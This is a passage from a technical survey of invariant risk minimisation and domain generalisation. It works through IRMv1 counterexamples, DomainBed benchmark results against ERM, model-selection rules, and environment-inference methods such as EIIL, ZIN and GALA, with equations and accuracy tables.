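u² + v² + 2uvdaₑ = ud + vaₑ

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves v(2ud − 1) = 0. Either v = 0, so the predictor ignores colour, or u = 1/(2d). In the second case v² = 1/2 − 1/(4d²), which is positive only if d is above 0.707, meaning that the digit disagrees with the label in fewer than 14.64% of cases. The original Coloured MNIST, at 25%, is well above this limit, so it has no such solution. At 10%, the second case gives u = 0.625 and v = 0.331.

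| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss, 20% environment | Loss, 25% environment | Loss when colour disagrees in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0.800 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| IRMv1 | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.607 |

The digit predictor and the mixed predictor both have zero penalty, so IRMv1 selects the mixed one, which has the lower training loss. The mixed predictor puts more weight on colour than ERM does and has a higher loss than ERM when the colours reverse. In this example, the extra weight on colour affects only the size of the predictions. The digit has the larger weight in all three predictors, so it determines the sign of the output, and the predicted label is right 90% of the time.

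The penalty misses the problem because it only tests whether scaling all the outputs up or down would help. When digit and colour are both +1, the mixed predictor outputs 0.956, and the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When the digit is +1 and the colour −1, it outputs 0.294, and the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5. The first output is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel exactly in the derivative. Adding environments would not help the penalty detect them, because u = 1/(2d) makes the derivative zero at every level of colour disagreement, including the 90% in the last column. Extra environments could help only by making colour a poorer predictor on average.

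The full IRM problem requires the average label for each output to match across environments. The mixed predictor doesn't meet this requirement, and the digit is the only informative representation that does. CLOvE would also detect the errors, and V-REx would detect the unequal losses.

### When the invariance is right but the predictor is poor

Kamath and colleagues show that IRM can select a poor predictor even when the full problem is solved, because an invariant predictor's loss may still change between environments. In an invented example, one feature gives the right label in 95% of clear photographs and 50% of blurred ones, and another is right in 80% of both. Their mistakes coincide more often in some environments than in others, so a model that combined them would not be invariant. If 90% of the training photographs are clear, the first feature has an error of 9.5%, against 20% for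 the second, and IRM selects the first. In a new environment where 10% are clear, the first feature's error is 45.5%, while the second's is still 20%.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that several sets of variables can be invariant at once because of the causal structure, not faulty estimation. If the environments meet certain conditions, the direct causes of the label are the only minimal invariant set, meaning that removing any variable from it would break the invariance. Every other invariant set then contains those causes, so two unrelated invariant features could not compete as they do in the example with blurred photographs.

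Limited data cause a further problem. With 10,000 examples per environment, the measured coefficient of the digit has a standard error of 0.006, so it will almost never be exactly equal in two environments. A test that requires exact equality would therefore reject the digit as well as the colour and leave only a constant. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling for this reason. A usable test has to allow small differences, and it works only if the coefficients of non-invariant features differ between environments by clearly more than the sampling error. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* calls this gap a margin. In the two-bit example, the coefficients of colour differ by 0.1. The standard error of that difference is 0.012 with 10,000 examples per environment, but 0.12 with 100, which is too large to tell colour from a stable feature.

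### Which shifts favour IRM

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) defend IRM for some kinds of shift. They compare how many examples IRM and ERM need to come close to the best predictor for new environments.

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, and both ERM and IRM converge to the right predictor. When the set of candidate models is large, they also need similar amounts of data, so the penalty offers no advantage.

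The outcome changes if some inputs are effects of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both an input and the label. ERM then relies on those inputs no matter how much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance r of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The guarantee requires sufficiently varied environments and equal label noise in all of them. The result extends to labels that depend on the causes through a polynomial, but the number of environments must then grow as nᵖ for n inputs and degree p. Ten inputs and a cubic relation would need roughly a thousand environments.

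One test of the theory compared IRM with ERM on four versions of the coloured digits, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the original, colour depends on the noisy label. In the second, it depends on the random flips that create the label noise, and the third combines the two. IRM had lower test error than ERM on all three, but its error on the second was 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while ERM's was 0.7. The fourth version has no label noise, and the link between colour and label comes from choosing which combinations of digit and colour enter the dataset. This is a covariate shift, and IRM did no better than ERM.

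This defence is compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result. The guarantees assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of the underlying features, even when the label is a polynomial function of those features. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow any mixture that loses no information, which is closer to how pixels relate to an animal's shape.

### When the invariant features determine the label

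Coloured MNIST without label noise probably resembles most image datasets more closely than the original does. People label a photograph of an animal by looking at the animal, so once its shape is known, the background adds no information about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such invariant features fully informative. In the original Coloured MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because colour follows the noisy label and so carries information about it that the digit lacks.

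Their simplest example has two features with values 0 and 1. The invariant feature equals the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in, say, 90% of cases. A classifier that predicts 1 when the invariant feature plus half the spurious one exceeds 0.75 makes no errors on the four possible inputs. No other classifier can beat it in any environment where the features stay at 0 or 1, so it satisfies IRM's condition even with infinitely many such environments. But if a new environment sets the spurious feature to 2, the classifier predicts 1 for every example.

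Fully informative features also limit what any method can achieve. Suppose that in training all cows differ clearly in shape from all camels. Many boundaries then separate the two perfectly, and the data do not determine which is correct. If a new environment contains animals with intermediate shapes, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Linear regression does not have this problem, because the data fix the slope of the line and the line extends to new values. Linear classification therefore requires the assumption that the invariant features in new environments take only values seen in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) similarly concludes that a predictor that is optimal in every training domain generalises if its representation is invariant and the training data cover all values of the causal features.

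Both ERM and IRM can fail when the spurious features move outside their training range. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues fix this with an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict well. In their example, a representation with both features carries 1.47 bits, and one with either feature alone carries 1 bit. The spurious feature alone gives a 10% error rate and the invariant feature alone gives no errors, so the bottleneck favours the invariant feature.

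The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance condition. Suppose the label depends on whether two invariant bits are equal, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts the label slightly better. The two invariant bits carry more information than the spurious one, so the bottleneck favours the spurious one. Only the change in its relation to the label between environments gives it away. The combined objective therefore keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds a term for the variance of the model's output:

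Σₑ [ℓₑ(Φ) + λ (dℓₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² + γ Var(Φ)]

The variance is a proxy for the amount of information, which is hard to measure directly. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers the maximum possible entropy.

In theory, combining IRM with the bottleneck works for both fully and partially informative features, but the experiments are less clear. On a synthetic classification task with fully informative features and three environments, the error was 0.42 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM, and adding the bottleneck to either reduced it to zero. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck still had an error of only 0.02, but the combined method's error rose to 0.43, close to the 0.46 of plain IRM. On another task, with partially informative features and six environments, plain IRM did best at 0.14, followed by the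 combined method at 0.19 and ERM with the bottleneck at 0.26. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues recommend the combined method when the type of feature is unknown. Their results suggest that its two penalties are difficult to balance, and they attributed its poor performance on an image dataset to tuning.

Later evidence is mixed too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, cites a study by Yoshida and Naganuma in which IRM with the bottleneck was consistently calibrated across sources. It also cites a case study in which plain IRM did little better than ERM at natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

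### The cost of more environments

Adding environments can remove useful features, although Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold suggests collecting as many as possible. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each additional domain adds a condition the representation must meet, so the set of invariant features can shrink but never grow. A measurement with a stable relation to the diagnosis in nine hospitals is lost if a tenth hospital records it differently, even though it would still be useful in most new hospitals. The paper proposes also learning invariances that hold within subsets of the domains.

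This appears to contradict Peters and colleagues, in whose setting adding environments can only enlarge the set of identified causes. They assume that the relation between the causes and the outcome never changes, so an extra environment can rule out only false candidates. If that relation differs in even one environment, the same test starts to reject true causes.

Computation is another obstacle, because invariant causal prediction searches every subset of the variables. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) finds that the problem itself limits how far an exact method can avoid this search, even for linear relations, and proposes a regularised method instead.

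## Real image domains: penalties against ordinary training

The small models show how the penalties can fail, but not how often they fail on real images, where nobody can count the features that vary. By 2020 many papers had reported gains over ERM, each with its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, built a software testbed called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports their comparison of fourteen methods.

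DomainBed contains seven datasets. Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are turned by a different angle in each domain. The other five datasets are real. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and OfficeHome and DomainNet also vary the style. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, with each location as a domain.

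In each experiment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. They gave every method 20 random hyperparameter settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks. For the real datasets they fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation omits each training domain in turn and picks the setting that does best on the omitted domains. Test-domain validation uses images from the hidden domain, which nobody has in practice, so its results only indicate what better selection might achieve. The table gives average accuracy over all seven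 datasets, in per cent.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

ERM led under all three rules. CORAL scored highest of the fourteen methods with training-domain validation, at 67.5. It penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. No method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

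Most of the penalties' deficit against ERM comes from DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9, IRM 33.9 and V-REx 33.6. On the other four real datasets, V-REx averaged 69.0, ERM 68.9 and IRM 68.5. The DomainNet scores of IRM and V-REx also varied widely between repetitions, with standard errors of nearly 3 points against 0.1 for ERM, so these scores probably depended on which settings the random search drew.

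### Choosing λ without the test domain

Training-domain validation measures average error on a mixture of the training domains, which is almost the same quantity that ERM minimises. A penalty sacrifices some accuracy on that mixture to improve balance, so choosing λ by training-domain validation tends to give a value too small to have much effect.

Coloured MNIST is the extreme case. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, predicting from colour is about 85% accurate on the validation images and predicting from shape about 75%, so the rule picks a network that uses colour, whatever the training method. If the rule uses test-domain images instead, it can pick a network that uses shape. The next table shows Coloured MNIST separately from the five real datasets.

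| Method | Coloured MNIST, training-domain validation | Coloured MNIST, test-domain validation | Real datasets, training-domain validation | Real datasets, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

When test-domain images are used to select models, IRM and V-REx go from tying with ERM on Coloured MNIST to leading it by about ten points. On the real datasets, ERM stays ahead under this selection rule, and IRM's score falls. The score can fall because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed the rule to consider only the final network from each run, which excludes early stopping.

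Coloured MNIST alone can change the overall ranking. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods in the first version of the study, released in 2020. IRM trailed ERM by 66.0 to 67.0 with training-domain validation but led by 69.2 to 68.9 with test-domain validation. That lead came entirely from Coloured MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2 and ERM scored 58.5. ERM averaged almost two points more on the other six datasets.

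Leave-one-domain-out validation seems better suited to the penalties because it tests the model on a domain it wasn't trained on, but it leaves few domains for training. Coloured MNIST has only two training environments, so omitting one leaves a single loss, whose variance is zero. V-REx then trains identically at every λ, and validation can't distinguish between the values. A dataset with four domains has only two left for training after one is held out for testing and another for validation.

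Calibration is another possible criterion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, adapted the rule of Wald and colleagues to choose among networks saved at different points of a single training run. Choosing by calibration error alone picked the untrained network in about 95% of OfficeHome runs, with a test accuracy of 2 to 3%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

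They therefore considered only networks within half a point of the best validation accuracy. On OfficeHome and Terra Incognita this improved calibration in the hidden domain, but accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. The same rule would exclude the shape-based network on Coloured MNIST, which is ten points below the best validation score.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always pick the most accurate network. If two networks disagree about one image, a new domain could consist entirely of that image, with either network's answer as the correct label. Every selection rule therefore depends on an assumption about the new domain. Later work on class-level shift relies on such an assumption when it tunes λ against a made-up attribute.

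### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues trained 540 networks with ERM, IRM, V-REx, group DRO and CORAL on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. In one part of the study, they averaged over three hyperparameter settings instead of choosing one. ERM scored 65.8 on OfficeHome and 46.2 on Terra Incognita, while V-REx scored 57.6 and 40.5.

In DomainBed, where each method could use the best of 20 settings, V-REx had performed about as well as ERM on both datasets. V-REx scored 66.4 and 46.4, while ERM scored 66.5 and 46.1. Tuning therefore seems to matter far more for V-REx than for ERM. This may be because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested, most of the methods can behave like ERM if the search sets their penalty close to zero.

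IRM's reported scores also vary between papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* lists averages of 52.2 for IRM and 59.8 for ERM on four of the real datasets, using ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. DomainBed's figures for the same four average 57.3 for IRM and 59.8 for ERM. Not every balancing penalty falls behind ERM, since Fishr averages 60.8 in the newer table.

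*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found almost no difference between IRM and ERM. Both averaged 62.2 on PACS. IRM scored 74.5 on VLCS and 56.1 on OfficeHome, compared with 74.3 and 56.5 for ERM. The paper's method, which adapts the assumed causal structure to the data, gained 2 to 4 points on these datasets.

Other benchmarks use shifts that arise in practice. WILDS contains ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lose a lot of accuracy on WILDS.

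### What pretraining changes

The choice of pretrained network often matters more than the choice of penalty. In DomainBed, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. Larger gains came from models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions from hundreds of millions of examples. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on features from pretrained models, pooling all the domains. DomainBed's fine-tuned ResNet-50 had reached 85.5% on PACS. The linear classifier reached 96.1% with the largest DINOv2 model tested, which learns from images without captions, and 98.6% with the largest CLIP model, leaving few errors for a penalty to correct.

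These scores may overstate how well the models handle new domains, because images collected from the web already include many cartoons and sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes CLIP training sets that exclude the styles in the test sets. When CLIP is trained on these sets, its performance drops to about the level of ImageNet-trained models, a result that *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends self-supervised pretraining, which does not use labels, to reduce this leakage of test information.

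In *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested whether good pretraining accounts for the results. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on DomainBed's five real datasets and divided the test images by how closely the original model matched each image to the text of its correct label.

| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
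|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the pretrained model worse, apparently because it lost useful features. CLIPood keeps the model close to its pretrained state and avoids this. But ERM raised a stronger CLIP model from 70.3 to 74.3 in *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025). *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing a pretrained model to be invariant could also make it forget features it learned from varied domains.

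CORAL trails ERM by 1.2 points on the poorly matched images. It should overtake ERM there if good pretrained features were hiding the benefit of balancing domains, so this is evidence against pretraining as the whole explanation, although Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM or V-REx. There was also plenty of room for improvement on Terra Incognita, where ERM scored 39.0, CORAL 39.6 and a network that had also trained on the test location 92.4.

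### Weak penalties, few environments or the wrong shifts

On Coloured MNIST, the penalties resemble ERM because validation chooses too small a λ. On the real datasets, IRM and V-REx still performed worse than ERM when test-domain images were used to choose λ, so poor validation does not explain those results. Stronger penalties were available and did not help, unless 20 settings were too few to find a good one. The poor results of untuned V-REx suggest that stronger penalties often hurt performance.

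A penalty could also fail to make the network invariant, and we cannot tell this from accuracy alone. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a separate measure of invariance. It takes the relation between representation and label in one environment, applies it to the inputs of another, and checks whether it gives the right average label there. ERM scores 1 and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0. A constant representation also scores 0, so the criterion is useful only alongside accuracy.

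Most real datasets in DomainBed have only three training domains, probably far below Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for the number of environments. DomainNet has five, yet the penalties did worst there. It also has many more classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of domains.

The kind of environment may matter more. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a third training environment to Coloured MNIST. When the added environment linked colour to the label in the usual direction but more weakly, a large gap remained between the worst and the typical test environment. Adding an environment with the link reversed nearly closed the gap. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) point out in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* that choosing such environments deliberately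 is difficult because one must already know which feature is spurious.

The best-supported explanation is the kind of shift these benchmarks contain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that the domains in every dataset except Coloured MNIST change how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. This is close to covariate shift, under which theory predicts no advantage for IRM. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose a test of this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. If relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy in a new domain, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data should not reliably do better there. Coloured MNIST meets this condition, since relying on colour raises accuracy in training and lowers it at test. In most of the leading benchmarks they examined, accuracy on familiar data and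 accuracy in the new domain rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. They conclude that these benchmarks cannot show whether removing spurious features helps.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise distinguishes strong shifts in a few features, as in Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, from the subtle shifts in many features typical of DomainBed. Even with a strong shift, the advantage of a penalty can be small. On the paper's version of Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training images and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

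Averages may also hide harmful shifts within the benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They found coherent groups, sometimes making up more than half of a test set. A penalty could help on these images only if the misleading feature also varies across the training domains.

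## Unlabelled backgrounds: inferring the environments

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which environment each training example came from. Most datasets don't include this information. Waterbirds, the set of composite photographs on which Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, has become the standard test for methods that work without it. Its 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Here, methods are trained on the images and bird labels, without the background labels, and are scored by worst-group accuracy.

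As with the coloured digits, a random split of the images would not help. A useful split has to separate the images by how the background relates to the bird, which seems to require the missing background labels.

### Choosing environments that maximise the penalty

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed finding this split from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

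1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed, and assign the training examples to two environments so that the model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environments.

In step 2, each example has its own probability of belonging to the first environment, and gradient ascent adjusts these probabilities.

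The reduced version of the coloured digits shows which examples end up in which inferred environment. Suppose the reference model is the colour predictor 0.7·C. The IRMv1 derivative is an average over images, and each image contributes −0.42 if its colour matches its label and +2.38 otherwise. In the pooled data, 85% of images match, so the contributions cancel. The penalty is largest when one environment holds all the matching images and the other holds the rest. The derivatives are then −0.42 and +2.38, compared with −0.14 and +0.14 in the original environments.

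After this split, the best coefficient for colour is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The digit's best coefficient is still 0.5 in both, because the digit is wrong equally often whether or not the colour matches. IRM's penalty therefore favours dropping colour much more strongly than it did in the original environments. Colour's error rate is now 0% in one environment and 100% in the other, so Group DRO would drop it too, since the digit's worst error is only 25%.

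Creager and colleagues prove a general version for binary features. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that violates invariance most separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it does not.

On Coloured MNIST, IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. ERM reached 13.8%. For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. Average accuracy was less than half a percentage point below ERM's. Most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land were in the same inferred environment. The gain was smaller on CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task, where worst-group accuracy rose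 from 61.6% to 67.0%. Group DRO with true labels reached 69.8%.

### The reference model must rely on the spurious feature

A fully trained network classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 240 with the wrong background, so there are no mistakes to learn from. EIIL worked better on this dataset when the reference model's training was stopped early. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

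They tested this dependence on Coloured MNIST by varying the label noise, which sets how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% noise, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and ERM learns colour. In this range, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL fell behind IRM but still beat ERM. Below 10%, ERM performed well and EIIL failed.

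The calculation above explains the failure. With 5% noise, the reference model relies on the digit, so step 2 separates the images whose digit matches the label from those whose digit does not. The digit's best coefficient becomes +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, while colour's is 0.7 in both. The invariant learner therefore discards the digit and keeps colour. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour predictor, EIIL did well at every noise level, but writing such a predictor requires knowing which feature is spurious.

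### Two processes that produce the same data

A better reference model cannot solve this problem in general. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that the pooled data may not determine which feature is invariant. Their example has a label and two binary features, which one can think of as the shape and colour of a digit. Both labels are equally common, and the pooled data look like this:

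| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Coloured MNIST is one process that produces these data. Shape determines the label with 25% noise, and the label then determines colour. Colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images, so shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of them. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

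The roles can also be reversed. Colour determines the label with 15% noise, and the label determines shape, which matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time overall, and both features match it in 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of images. Every row of the table is the same as before, but colour is now the invariant feature.

An algorithm that receives only images and labels cannot distinguish these processes, even with unlimited data. It will compute the same partition in both cases and train the same classifier on it. Suppose that at test time the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that uses shape is then right 75% of the time if shape is invariant and 10% if colour is. A classifier that uses colour is right 10% of the time if shape is invariant and 85% if colour is. Using both features does not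 help, since each is spurious under one of the processes.

Knowing the true environments resolves the ambiguity. If shape is invariant, the best coefficient for colour differs between environments, as in the original Coloured MNIST. If colour is invariant, its coefficient is 0.7 in both environments, while the coefficient for shape is 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. One can factor any joint distribution into conditional distributions, taking the variables in any order, so one can draw the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, then the invariant feature given both. This reproduces the pooled data exactly, with the spurious feature acting as the cause of the label.

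EIIL can still succeed on Coloured MNIST because it relies on the extra assumption that the feature an ordinary network learns most easily is the spurious one. Lin and colleagues tested a case where this is false by building MCOLOR, a version of the coloured digits that follows the reversed process. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environments given | Coloured MNIST (shape invariant) | MCOLOR (colour invariant) |
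|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL performs as badly on MCOLOR as ERM does on Coloured MNIST. Only IRM, which has the true environments, does well on both.

### Auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use an additional variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments using Z alone. The objective is

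min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K: ℓ(w∘Φ) + λ Σₖ [ℓₖ(w∘Φ) − ℓₖ(wₖ∘Φ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on all the data and ℓₖ is the loss on environment k. All environments share the classifier w, while wₖ is the best classifier for environment k alone. Each bracket is the amount environment k would gain from having its own classifier. The partition ρ is chosen to make these gains large, and the representation Φ is chosen to keep them small.

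Whether this works depends on two conditions. Let H(Y|·) be the lowest expected loss achievable when predicting the label Y from the variables listed after the bar. This is the conditional entropy when the loss is cross-entropy and the partition puts each example in exactly one environment.

- **Preserving invariance:** H(Y|X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y|X_v) for every possible ρ, where X_v stands for the invariant features. Once these are known, no partition based on Z helps to predict the label.
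- **Exposing spurious features:** for every spurious feature X_s, there is some ρ for which H(Y|X_s) − H(Y|X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least a fixed positive amount. Some partition based on Z makes the feature's relation to the label change.

Suppose Z is the date of each coloured digit, and colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in the first half of the year and 20% in the second. Both conditions hold, because the date gives no further information about the label once the digit is known, and splitting the year in half shows that colour's relation to the label changes. If Z were the label itself, the first condition would fail, because splitting by label would make even the digit's relation to the label differ between environments.

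Lin and colleagues prove that, when both conditions hold, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features for a suitable λ. The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding other features does not cancel a spurious feature's penalty. The two conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, some partition penalises an invariant feature, and ZIN discards that feature. If the second fails, a spurious feature carries no penalty and lowers the loss, so ZIN keeps it. The guarantee covers selecting features from a list and, with some changes, linear representations, but not neural networks in general. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* adds that even when the environments identify the invariant features, finding them may take an impractical amount of computation.

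A partition violates the first condition if it is computed from inputs and labels, or if it gives every example its own freely chosen weight, as EIIL does. With that much freedom, a partition can make any feature look unstable, including the digit. EIIL avoids this on Coloured MNIST only because its reference model stays fixed and relies on colour.

Lin and colleagues test the conditions directly in one simulation, where each example has two spatial coordinates and the strength of the spurious correlation varies only along the second. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

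| Information used to form environments | Preserves invariance | Exposes the spurious feature | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | Yes | Yes | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | Yes | No | 16.8% |
| Inputs | No | Yes | 26.0% |
| Inputs and labels | No | Yes | 58.9% |

ERM scored 16.6% in the same setting, so a poorly chosen variable can be as bad as none.

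The gains on real datasets were smaller but useful. In one task, the model had to tell whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were smiling. Most of the women in the training set were smiling, and most of the men were not. ZIN did not receive gender, but it could form environments from other attributes, such as glasses or a big nose. With one attribute, its worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 50.5% for EIIL and 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender.

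Lin and colleagues trained house-price models on houses built up to 1950 and tested them on newer ones, using the year of construction as Z. The worst squared error was 0.48 for ZIN, 0.67 for ERM and 1.39 for EIIL. IRM with hand-made ten-year segments scored 0.68, no better than ERM.

A third task was to classify land cover from satellite data, training on other continents and testing on Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% when it formed environments from location but only 62.5% when it used climate. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it probably violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, which suggests its assumption about the easier feature happened to hold on this task.

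Lin and colleagues advise choosing variables that are related to the label only through the invariant features and are never direct causes or effects of the label. Applying this advice takes some knowledge of how the data arose. Testing the first condition would require knowing the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find.

### The same ambiguity in graphs

Graphs raise the same problem, and recorded environments are often expensive to obtain for them. In drug discovery, a model receives a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and predicts its activity. One part of the graph may determine the label while another only tends to occur with it in the training data. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies this with artificial graphs made of two pieces. Suppose the invariant piece fails to match the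 label 20% of the time in every environment, while the spurious piece fails to match it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both mismatch rates are 20%, so the data would look the same if the two pieces swapped roles.

Creating new environments by recombining pieces of graphs can make matters worse. If a model mistakes the spurious piece for the invariant one, it keeps the spurious piece and the old label but attaches random invariant pieces. The truly invariant piece then agrees with the label only half the time, which is chance level.

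Chen and colleagues propose two minimal assumptions for learning without recorded environments. The relation between every spurious piece and the label must vary across the training environments, and the invariant and spurious pieces must not be equally strongly related to the label in any of them. They argue that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it appears to exclude only cases where the two relations are equally strong. In the counterexample, two processes produce the same data, one with colour as the invariant piece and the other with shape. Both satisfy the second assumption, because colour is more strongly related to the label than shape in every environment.

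Besides these two assumptions, their proof requires knowing the size of the invariant piece and dividing the graphs into two sets whose spurious pieces have nothing in common beyond the label. Their method, GALA, makes this division by training an assistant model with ERM and separating the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. GALA then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two sets.

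On three-class artificial graphs where the invariant piece matched the label 70% of the time and the spurious piece 90%, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. When the invariant piece was the stronger one, matching the label 80% of the time compared with 60% for the spurious piece, GALA still led ERM by 84.3% to 77.3%. On six drug-discovery datasets, GALA beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points, while EIIL was below ERM on five of the six.

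### Inference without a labelled validation set

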